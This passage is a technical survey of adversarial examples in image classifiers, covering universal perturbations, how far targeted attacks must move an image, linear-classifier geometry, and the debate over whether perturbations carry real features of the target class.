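Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found the same relationship by letting PGD change only a random subset of the pixel values. The success rate dropped substantially only when the subset was smaller than about 10% of the total. With an L2 budget, success depended on ε multiplied by the square root of the share of values the attack could change, so an attacker limited to a quarter of the values needs twice the budget to succeed as often. Four attackers who each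 changed a different quarter would produce four exactly perpendicular perturbations, each about as likely to succeed as an unrestricted attack with half the budget. With an L∞ budget, success depended on ε multiplied by the share itself, so each of the four would need four times the budget.

### One perturbation for many target classes

The shared perturbation above sent every image to the same target. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, showed that one perturbation can also send different images to different targets. He used a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, took up to 160 images and chose a random target class for each. He then searched for a single perturbation using the gradient of the average loss over all the images. After 200 steps, the perturbation sent every image to its own target.

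This attack adds the same perturbation δ to every image, but the target classes differ. The target class therefore depends on the original image as well as on δ, so a detector given only δ could not identify it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary attacks behave this way, because Fort searched specifically for a perturbation that would work for many targets. He also needed perturbations much larger than the usual 8/255.

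Images of pure noise were as easy to attack in this way as photographs. Fort also tried 64 noisy copies of one photograph, each with its own target. The attack failed when the noise was slight, because the copies were nearly the same image. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, the attack worked as well as it did on 64 different photographs, but the network no longer recognised the original subject.

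He used these results to estimate how many regions of high confidence surround an image. Suppose that a perturbation sends each image to a random class out of C. The chance that all n images reach their chosen targets is (1/C)ⁿ, so there must be roughly

N ≈ Cⁿ

regions around each image for one perturbation to succeed on all of them. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is 10³⁰⁰. Fort concludes that a defender could never add all these regions to the training set with correct labels.

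The estimate assumes that labels are random, and the same attack could work with far fewer regions. Suppose each image has one direction that raises its own target's score, and these directions are perpendicular. If a step of length m is enough for one image, adding n such steps together works for all n images. The combined perturbation has length m√n, or about 12.6 times m for 160 images. This needs at most one region per class around each image, or 1,000 in total, and it would also explain why the perturbations had to be large.

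Another of Fort's experiments gives better evidence that the boundaries are complicated. He searched for two perturbations that define a flat slice through pixel space on which the labels form a picture. On the resulting slice, points labelled "laptop" spelled "AGI" and points labelled "turtle" formed a tortoise, against a background of points labelled "daisy". If the scores were linear, each class would occupy a single convex region of the slice, but the lettering and the tortoise are not convex.

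### Why one region can contain many confident areas

Fawzi and colleagues found an unbroken path between every pair of same-label images they tested, which suggests that each class has one connected region. This is compatible with there being a huge number of high-confidence areas around every image. Those areas contain only inputs to which the network gives a class a high probability, whereas a decision region also includes inputs for which the class is only narrowly ahead.

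Along a path through pixel space, the probability of "dog" could fall from 95% to 40% and then rise back to 95%, while no other class exceeds 30%. The label is "dog" all the way, so the path stays in one decision region but passes through two separate areas of high confidence. One connected region can contain any number of these areas. Even if the estimate of 10³⁰⁰ areas were right, they could all belong to just 1,000 connected regions, one for each class.

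A flat slice can also make a region look more fragmented than it is. The letters of "AGI" are separate on the slice, but paths outside the slice might join them, just as a cut through the crown of a tree shows separate circles of wood from branches that join at the trunk.

A target class therefore most likely occupies one sprawling region that comes close to a great many originals. This is inferred from samples, and none of these experiments checked whether the part of that region within the perturbation budget around a single original is connected.

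### How much further away is a chosen class?

If every class's region comes close to every image, reaching a chosen class should take only a little more distortion than reaching any wrong class. The June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this difference on the same pictures shrunk to different sizes, which varied the number of dimensions but kept the content the same.

The researchers used three collections: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten AI systems generated an image. They combined four network designs, four training or defence methods, four sizes and the three collections to produce 192 networks. For each network, they found the distortion at which 90% of untargeted attacks succeeded. They then did the same for targeted attacks on the most robust network for each collection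 and size.

They report squared errors, and the square roots of their ratios show how much longer the targeted perturbations were, on average across targets:

| Collection | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Food-30 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| ResynthDB | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |

Reaching a chosen class thus takes 1.5 to 2 times as much change to the image as reaching any wrong class. For the hardest target, the factor is between 1.7 and 2.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also report that every combination of source and target class was achievable in practice.

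The narrowing they report for larger images appears in VegSeed and Food-30, but ResynthDB ends with a higher ratio than it started with. They attribute the irregularities to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. Another possible cause is that the most robust network changes from one size to the next. For ResynthDB, it was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256×256 and a CLIP model with JPEG compression at 400×400, so this comparison mixes the effects of image size and network.

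They also give a theoretical reason for the small gap. In a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any set that fills a fixed share of the volume. If each of ten decision regions fills a tenth of pixel space, their proof implies that more than 99.9% of points lie within an L2 distance of 2.4 of any chosen region, whereas two random points in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart. An attacker starting from a random point would therefore need only a small change to reach any class.

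But photographs are not random points. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around all the images of each class. For 32×32 images of vegetable seeds, the average result corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem guarantees nothing about images packed into such a small volume, so the evidence for a small gap on real images comes from the experiments.

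The measurements also suggest that altered images gather even less when they are larger. On VegSeed, the distortion needed for targeted attacks fell from about 0.05 per pixel value at 64×64 to 0.01 at 400×400. Two photographs differ by roughly the same amount per pixel value at both sizes, so they are about five times as many perturbation lengths apart at 400×400. For the other two collections, the factors are about 3 and 4.

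### What a direct test would look like

Yang et al., Tramèr et al., Fort, and Malekzadeh Goradel et al. did not measure clustering by target class in pixel space. A direct test could count how often an altered image's nearest neighbour has the same target class, excluding other versions of the same original image.

The result might be slightly above chance. An attack can change the distance between two images by up to 2ε in either direction, so it can change which of two neighbours is closer if their distances differ by less than 4ε. Such near-ties are common in high dimensions. In the example with one shared perturbation for each target, images with different targets were about 2% further apart than images with the same target, which could make the same-target image the closer one in some near-ties.

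The right baseline is the same count on the original images, each labelled with the target class chosen for its attack, so that grouping already present before the attack is not attributed to it.

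## Do perturbations towards the same class point in the same direction?

In a linear classifier, perturbations towards the same class partly share a direction, but so do perturbations away from the same class. Both effects are weaker in deep networks because the best direction changes from image to image. Even so, a single fixed perturbation can change a deep network's label for most images.

### What a linear classifier predicts

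A linear classifier gives class c the score w_c · x + b_c, where w_c is a vector of weights and b_c is a constant. To move an image from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise t's score above s's. Adding δ changes the gap between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s) · δ

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along w_t − w_s. The smallest perturbation from s to t therefore has the same direction for every image of class s, unless a third class scores higher than t after that perturbation.

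Suppose the weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two perturbations with the same target t but different sources s and s′ then have the dot product

(w_t − w_s) · (w_t − w_s′) = w_t · w_t = 1

Each perturbation has length √2, so the cosine between the two is 1/2, an angle of 60°. Two perturbations with the same source and different targets share −w_s instead of w_t, and their cosine is also 1/2.

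| Two perturbations | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same source and target | cat → dog, cat → dog | 1 |
| Same target only | cat → dog, ship → dog | 1/2 |
| Same source only | cat → dog, cat → ship | 1/2 |
| No class in common | cat → dog, ship → truck | 0 |
| Target of one is source of the other | cat → dog, dog → ship | −1/2 |
| Opposite | cat → dog, dog → cat | −1 |

Perturbations that share a target class are therefore no more closely aligned than those that share a source class. This is still true if the attack uses only the signs of w_t − w_s, as an L∞ attack does. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, using only the signs reduces both cosines from 1/2 to 1/3.

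Some real classes resemble each other, which makes the groups even less distinct. Suppose the weights for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.5, as do those for "ship" and "truck", and that animals and vehicles are perpendicular. The perturbations cat → ship and dog → truck then have a cosine of 0.5, even though they share no source or target class. Perturbations could therefore form a broad "animal to vehicle" group as easily as a group for one target.

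### How much the direction depends on the image

In a deep network, the gradient of t's score near an image x takes the place of w_t, but unlike w_t it changes with x. Suppose the gradients of one class's score at two images have a cosine of ρ, while gradients for different classes are perpendicular. Every cosine in the table is then multiplied by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, two perturbations that share only a target have a cosine of 0.05, as in the earlier example.

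*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) compared three attacks, each using less information about the image than the last. The first used the gradients at each image and aimed at the nearest wrong class. The second used the same gradients but aimed at the average of all the other classes, so it moved away from the source class without a specific target. The third removed the network's nonlinear parts, which left one fixed perturbation for each source class.

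| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the nearest class, with the image's own gradients | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Away from the source class, with the image's own gradients | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
| One fixed perturbation per source class | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

On ImageNet, dropping the target lowered the fooling rate by only 3 percentage points, while dropping the image's own gradients lowered it by another 50. Some of the second drop comes from replacing the network with a crude linear copy, so differences between images may not explain all of it. The fixed perturbations still fooled the networks much more often than random ones, which succeeded 8–10% of the time. This is evidence for the source half of the linear account, because each fixed perturbation belongs to a source class and has no target.

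The MNIST network seems to have been close to linear. Gupta and colleagues found points on the boundaries between pairs of digits and fitted a flat surface to each boundary. The fit had an R² of at least 0.9 for 38 of 81 pairs. The shortest perturbations across a flat boundary are all parallel, so perturbations with the same source and target should be very similar in those cases. In an adversarially trained network, none of the 81 boundaries reached an R² of 0.9.

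### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations out of small perturbations for individual images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra perturbation that takes x + v across a decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
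5. Keep going through the images until v changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

They used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and let v change each pixel value by up to 10 levels out of 255. They then added v to 50,000 new images. This changed the predicted label for 93.7% of them on the network VGG-F, 93.3% on CaffeNet, 84.0% on ResNet-152, and between 77.8% and 78.9% on VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. With only 500 training images, which left at least half the classes without an image, v still changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of new images. So the algorithm doesn't need images from every class to find a direction that works on many of them.

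The attack had no target label, but the errors were still concentrated on a few labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class i to class j whenever the perturbation v caused most images of class i to be classified as j. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most of them led to one label. They suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of pixel space.

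The linear account could also explain the dominant labels. In a linear classifier, adding v to any image changes the score of class c by w_c · v, so misclassified images tend to be assigned to the class with the largest gain, whatever their original class. Several dominant labels could appear if a few classes gain almost equally, or if the gains vary from image to image, as they do in a deep network.

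Perturbations designed for one source class also affect others. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to send all images of one class to a chosen wrong class with a single perturbation. It also sent many images of other classes there, and they had to add a second term to the loss to limit this. A linear classifier with perpendicular weights would behave similarly. If s is the source class and t the target, a perturbation along w_t − w_s closes the gap between the scores of t and a third class u half as fast as the gap between those of t and s. If the gaps start out equal, doubling the perturbation's length is enough to make the classifier assign u's images to t as well.

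Each network has more than one universal perturbation. The five described earlier have pairwise cosines of up to 0.1, which is about what we would expect from random vectors in a shared 100-dimensional subspace, where cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1. These perturbations were untargeted, so their cosines don't show how similar two universal perturbations towards the same class would be.

### Why do universal perturbations exist?

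The shortest perturbation for an image is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it meets it, so it shows which way the boundary faces. The singular values described earlier showed that these directions have a lot in common across images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about such shared directions. Suppose the boundary near each image is flat and lies at a distance of 1, and the shortest perturbations all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v, with length of order √m, such that for most images, either adding or subtracting v changes the label.

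In a linear classifier with L classes, the differences w_i − w_j between the classes' weight vectors span L − 1 dimensions. A random perturbation within that space needs a length of order √(L − 1), which is about 32 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Random noise across all d pixel values needs a length of order √d, which is nearly 390 for ImageNet. The theorem has to allow the perturbation to be subtracted as well as added because of cases like a two-class linear classifier, where a vector that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other further from it.

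For deep networks, however, m is usually larger than the number of classes, so the theorem allows universal perturbations to be much longer than the ones that work in practice. The 2017 analysis therefore turned to the curvature of the decision boundary.

Suppose a cross-section of a decision region is a disc of radius 5, and an image lies 1 from the edge. The shortest way out has a length of 1. A sideways step, perpendicular to the shortest way out, reaches the edge after

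√(5² − 4²) = 3

The sideways step would never cross a flat boundary. But if the boundary curves around most images along the same sideways direction, that direction is a universal perturbation, even if it is perpendicular to every image's shortest perturbation. In this example, a step in the opposite direction works equally well, so two successful universal perturbations could have a cosine similarity of −1.

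The researchers tested the idea on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, by measuring the curvature of its decision boundaries near 100 training images. They kept the few directions with the largest average curvature and drew random vectors from the subspace they span. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations did worse. Different vectors from the curved subspace had cosines below 0.1 with each other, which would explain why universal perturbations are diverse.

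This is compatible with the flat boundaries that Gupta and colleagues found, although the two results seem to conflict. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundary was nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few, so a flat surface could fit it well. The two teams also used different images and networks.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without looking at decision boundaries. They used the Jacobian J(x), a matrix that gives the approximate change J(x)δ in a hidden layer's activations when δ is small. For a batch of images x₁, …, x_n, they searched for the δ that maximises

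‖J(x₁)δ‖^q + … + ‖J(x_n)δ‖^q

with the largest change to any pixel value held fixed. The norms inside the sum are q-norms. If q were 2 and the limit on δ were an L2 length, the answer would be the first singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked together. Khrulkov and Oseledets set q to 10 and used a generalised power method, which multiplies a starting vector by the Jacobians and their transposes over and over, rescaling it each time.

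With 64 images and a limit of 10 levels, the best perturbations changed 60% of labels for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. With 16 images, the rate for VGG-19 was 56%. The search uses no class labels, and the network usually gave the new labels low probabilities. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations disrupt low-level processing, such as edge detection. A direction can therefore change the labels of most images without being specific to any target class.

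Dohmatob and colleagues supply theory for methods of this kind. Their earlier result gives the share of images whose gradient direction has at least a length α inside a chosen subspace. A second result turns this into a guarantee about attacks. It uses an image's margin, which is its score divided by the length of its gradient and roughly measures the distance to the boundary. If the gradients are strong and change slowly enough, an attacker who stays within the subspace can fool at least this share of images:

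(share with a margin of at most αε/2) − (share whose gradients the subspace misses)

In the earlier example, a subspace captured the gradients of 73% of images with α = 0.5. If 95% of images have a margin of at most ε/4, the attacker fools the classifier on at least 95% − 27% = 68% of images. But this guarantee lets the attacker choose a different perturbation from the subspace for each image. The theory also covers only two classes, where all perturbations with the same target have the same source, so we can't use it to separate the two kinds of grouping.

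Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that universal perturbations can exist when no direction is special. If a decision region is a ball in 3,072 dimensions and the images are spread evenly through it, nearly all of them are close to the surface. Their formula implies that adding any fixed vector a tenth as long as the radius moves at least 97.8% of the images out of the ball. Real photographs are not spread like this. Random vectors fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, while a universal perturbation of the same length fooled it on 85%.

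### Do ordinary attacks use the shared directions?

A universal perturbation can work even if ordinary per-image perturbations look nothing like it, because it is much longer than the shortest perturbation for each image. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the L2 budget for a universal perturbation was 2,000. Their estimate of the random noise needed to fool a network implies that the shortest perturbation for most images had a length of only about 50.

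A vector of length 2,000 crosses a flat boundary 50 away if its cosine with the shortest perturbation is just

50 / 2,000 = 0.025

which is an angle of 88.6°. If two shortest perturbations have nothing in common except this small part, their cosine with each other is 0.025², or about 0.0006. That is well within the spread for random pairs of this size, so nobody could detect the shared part from a single pair.

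Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also added up the per-image perturbations for their training images and scaled the sum to the length of the universal perturbation. The scaled sum fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation did. This fits the linear account, in which perturbations from cat to dog and from dog to cat cancel out. It doesn't rule out a shared direction for each target, because the sum combined perturbations towards all the targets.

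Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations shared directions more strongly on MNIST. They computed single-step perturbations for individual test images, and the singular values of the matrix of these perturbations fell quickly. A random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on 36% of other test images. Their fixed perturbation for the digit 0 also had a high cosine similarity with the first few singular vectors, so perturbations from ordinary attacks on this network lie partly along the shared directions. However, single-step attacks depend only on the gradient at the original image, and this network's boundaries were unusually flat.

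For an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly and the 36% figure dropped to 1.7%. Such a network is harder to fool in any direction, so the slower fall in singular values is better evidence than the 1.7% that perturbations share directions less.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked whether the image or the perturbation controls the network's output. They separately gave VGG-19 the original image, the perturbation, and their sum. VGG-19 produces 1,000 scores for each input, one per class. They measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part.

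They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. When the sum got the same label as one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores were the more strongly correlated with the sum's in 96% of cases. They then tried a universal perturbation towards "sea lion". The scores for the altered image followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the original, so the photograph behaved like background noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also had more influence than the image, but by a smaller amount.

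An ordinary PGD attack towards "sea lion" gave the opposite result. It changed the label, but the scores for the altered image still resembled those for the original, and the perturbation alone behaved like noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a per-image perturbation works only in combination with its image. A universal perturbation can't depend on any particular image, so it has to produce the target's score on its own.

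This is good evidence that ordinary attacks don't simply reproduce the universal perturbation, but weaker evidence that they share nothing, because the main comparison used only one photograph and one target class. A correlation across 1,000 scores could also easily miss a shared part that makes up 5% of a perturbation's squared length.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most useful number would be the cosine between ordinary perturbations made for different images, grouped by source and target class. Recent papers measure related quantities. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations occupy a few dominant singular directions, but this seems to describe each perturbation on its own. Low rank in this sense doesn't make perturbations for different images alike. For example, a pattern of vertical stripes has rank 1 when treated as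 a grid of numbers, yet two such patterns with different spacings can have a cosine of zero.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks an adversarial example a second time and compares the two perturbations. In a linear classifier, a second attack that returns the image to its source class would exactly reverse the first. The second perturbations were often not exact reversals, even when both attacks used the same method. Attacks that follow the gradient came closer than attacks that alter a few pixels at a time. For HSJA, an attack that doesn't use gradients, the two perturbations were nearly perpendicular on ImageNet. If two perturbations of the same image can differ this much, perturbations of different images probably have even less in common.

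Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the linear formula. They trained small linear networks containing a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the directions for different classes have to overlap. The best perturbation from class j to class k is again proportional to the difference between the two classes' weights, mapped back to the input. PGD perturbations had an average cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. If the parts of the perturbations that don't match the prediction are unrelated, two perturbations with the same source and target would have a cosine of about 0.94 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

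Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a type of deep network, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation changed the score of every class other than the source and target, and compared these changes with a prediction based only on the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10. However, the network with the 2-dimensional layer classified only 59% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89% for the other. They attribute the drop in correlation to the smaller overlap between classes, which means attacks have little effect on scores other than those of the source and target.

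The prediction is identical for all attacks with the same source and target, so a high correlation means those attacks changed the scores in similar ways. They didn't necessarily change the pixels in similar ways, because the researchers calculated each push from the gradients at that image. Two perturbations can be perpendicular in pixel space and still have the same effect on the network's output.

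## Do perturbations carry features of the target class or exploit quirks of one network?

Ordinary attacks mostly produce perturbations that carry real features of the target class. A new network trained on pictures of other things that an attacker has perturbed towards "ship" can learn to recognise real ships. But an attacker can construct perturbations that work on only one network, and a new network learns almost nothing from them.

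### Features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

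E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. To see how a classifier comes to depend on one, suppose that each image consists of just two independent numbers, both normally distributed:

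| | Average for class +1 | Average for class −1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible number | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Faint number | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.025 |

Either number alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can reverse the sign of a typical faint number but can only reduce a typical visible number from 1 to 0.8, so the faint number is non-robust and the visible one is robust.

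The best classifier for these images is right 99.8% of the time. It weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives the visible number a weight of 4 and the faint number a weight of 80. An attack with a budget of 0.2 therefore moves the faint number by almost 0.2 and the visible number by only 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues analyse classifiers of this kind and prove that, for a fixed total variance, they are least vulnerable when the variance is equal in every direction.

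### Training a network on wrong labels

To find out whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose only reliable connection to their labels was the perturbation:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a target class for each image. In the random version, every class was equally likely. In the fixed version, the target was the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer".
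3. They used 100 steps of PGD to push the image towards its target, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person. In the random version, about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its true label by chance, but this doesn't help the new network because each wrong label is just as common as the true one.

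| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common. Restricted ImageNet combines 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dog breeds, so accuracy on it may depend mostly on how well a network recognises dogs.

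The 43.7% accuracy is the more surprising CIFAR-10 result, even though it is lower, because a network that learned only what people can see would label real cats as "deer" and get almost nothing right.

The two-number example has a similar outcome. In the fixed version, originals from class −1 get the label +1. After the attack, their visible number averages −0.99 and their faint number +0.15. A classifier fitted to these images gives the visible number a weight of about −4 and the faint one a weight of about 240. The weight on the visible number has the wrong sign for unaltered images, but the classifier still labels about 90% of them correctly.

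*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

### Why shared features don't make perturbations close

In the random version, the original photographs are unrelated to their new labels. The new network can recognise real dogs only if the perturbations towards "dog", across many originals, share features that real photographs of dogs also have. Perturbations therefore contain structure specific to the target class.

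Perturbations that carry features of the same target class can still be far apart. In the earlier idealised example, a linear classifier could identify the target class almost perfectly even though the silhouette score was only 0.02. That example gave each class a single shared direction. A class could also have many features, with each perturbation using only a few of them.

Suppose that "dog" has 1,000 faint patterns, all perpendicular to one another, and each perturbation contains ten of them chosen at random. Two perturbations towards "dog" then have an average cosine similarity of 0.01, and about 90% of pairs have no pattern in common. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so about 5,000 get the label "dog", and each pattern appears in about 50 of them. A network could learn many of the patterns even though most pairs of perturbations would look unrelated.

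Nor does the experiment bring the altered images together, since each stays close to its own original.

### Could the new network be learning something else?

Gabriel Goh objected that robust features could leak into the random version. The two-number example shows how this could happen if the faint number is removed and the labels are assigned at random. The visible number then averages 0 under both labels, and an attack with a budget of 0.2 moves the averages to +0.2 and −0.2. With enough images, a new classifier could learn the correct rule from this small difference and get 97.7% of unaltered images right without using any non-robust features.

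Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this leakage can happen, but reply that it can't fully explain the 43.7% from the fixed version. There, originals from class −1 start with an average visible number of −1, and the attack moves it only to −0.8. These images are labelled +1, so the new classifier learns the rule backwards and gets only 2.3% of unaltered images right.

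Leakage could explain part of the 63.3%, and Goh found that leaked features gave a small amount of accuracy. But the difference between the two results doesn't measure leakage, because the visible features in the fixed version mislead the new network.

Goh also pointed out that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad, because adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one can produce a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues again cite the fixed version in reply. There, an attack on such a feature would change only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label, so the new network would do badly on unaltered images.

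Another possible explanation is that the new network copies the old one. Eric Wallace showed that networks can learn from ordinary images that another network has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures. If it copies the features that the old network uses, that is what they were claiming. They suggest, for example, that a network might label a horse on a green background "frog", and that this label would teach a new network the real connection between frogs and green backgrounds.

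This reply is convincing about accuracy on unaltered images, because a network can't recognise real photographs using features that those photographs lack. But all the perturbations come from one network, so the experiment reveals only the features that this network happened to use.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that different networks tend to learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer. They trained five architectures on images perturbed to make a ResNet-50 predict a target class, with each image labelled as its target and one fixed target for each original class. The architectures that then scored higher on the ordinary test set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

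### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations without any such features. He trained a network f to attack and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀, which had the same architecture but started from different random weights. His attack starts from an image x of class y and looks for a perturbation that makes this sum small:

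L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes f towards the target class t, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. A real feature of the target class would probably affect all eleven networks, so the attack has to use something that affects only f.

He tested the resulting examples on a newly trained network that the attack had not used. He then repeated the fixed version of the relabelling experiment and scored the new network's predictions in two ways. The first score counts "cat" as correct for an unaltered image of a cat. The second counts "deer" as correct for that image, because a network that had learned only from the visible content would predict "deer".

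| Attack | Fools f | Fools another network | Unaltered images, true labels | Unaltered images, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fools the original network almost as often as PGD does, but the examples rarely transfer, and the new network learns almost nothing about the target classes from them. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with such examples and found the same, getting 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones.

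His examples therefore show that an image can cross into a class's decision region without gaining the class's usual features. The examples might still share a pattern that only f responds to. But if that pattern were strong and easy to learn, we would expect the new network to rely on it and ignore the visible content. It learned mostly from the visible content, so any shared pattern was probably weak.

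Engstrom and colleagues don't dispute the result. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing the quirks of individual networks won't remove those. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples fit their trend, because the examples don't transfer to other networks and a network trained on them doesn't learn the target classes.

In their reply, they also claim that networks trained on the fixed version learn to associate labels with non-robust features better than with visible ones. Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD support this for L2 attacks, where the figure for the true labels is higher (33.2% against 27.3%). For L∞ attacks it is lower (23.7% against 40.4%). Nakkiran also used an L2 budget of 2.5, five times that of the original experiment. Which kind of feature networks learn better therefore seems to depend on the attack and the training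 set-up.

Nakkiran also made a data set that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the images had wrong labels. A simple linear rule can tell the two kinds apart even when an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a network had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability in this case came from memorising wrong labels.

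### Universal perturbations carry less of the useful signal

Universal perturbations are the most widely shared kind, so they might contain the clearest version of the target's features. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this with the random version of the relabelling experiment on ImageNet-M10, which has ten classes that each combine six ImageNet classes. One training set contained perturbations made for individual images, and the other contained universal perturbations towards each target.

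| Images and budget | Per-image perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, L2 budget of 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The results for universal perturbations are above the 10% expected from guessing, but not impressive, because a network with entirely random features can score over 30% on ImageNet-M10 if its final classifier learns from correctly labelled images.

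Park and colleagues kept only the images on which a universal perturbation fooled the network. They reduced the number of images with ordinary perturbations to match, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the difference.

They also varied the number of images for which each perturbation had to work:

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
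| Accuracy on unaltered images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy falls overall, though not steadily. The drop isn't explained by a perturbation having to split its budget between two images. Park and colleagues tested this by training on ordinary perturbations made with half the budget, which gave 76.6% accuracy, far higher than the 57.1% for perturbations shared by two images.

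Another possibility is that the new network learns to detect the universal perturbation itself, which is easy because the pattern is fixed, without learning fainter features that also occur in real photographs. Park and colleagues used the same perturbation for each batch of images, which would encourage this. But using more distinct perturbations improved accuracy only slightly. Making perturbations for a narrower set of originals didn't help much either. Accuracy was 23.9% when each perturbation had to work only for images from one source class, and 27.1% for a single subclass, such as one breed of dog.

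The low accuracy is surprising because the universal perturbations looked more like their targets than ordinary ones did. When magnified, some showed bird heads or the outlines of cars, and the patches that looked most like the target also fooled the network most effectively. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent when shifted across the image, while ordinary ones shifted by more than eight pixels reached their target only at the rate expected by chance.

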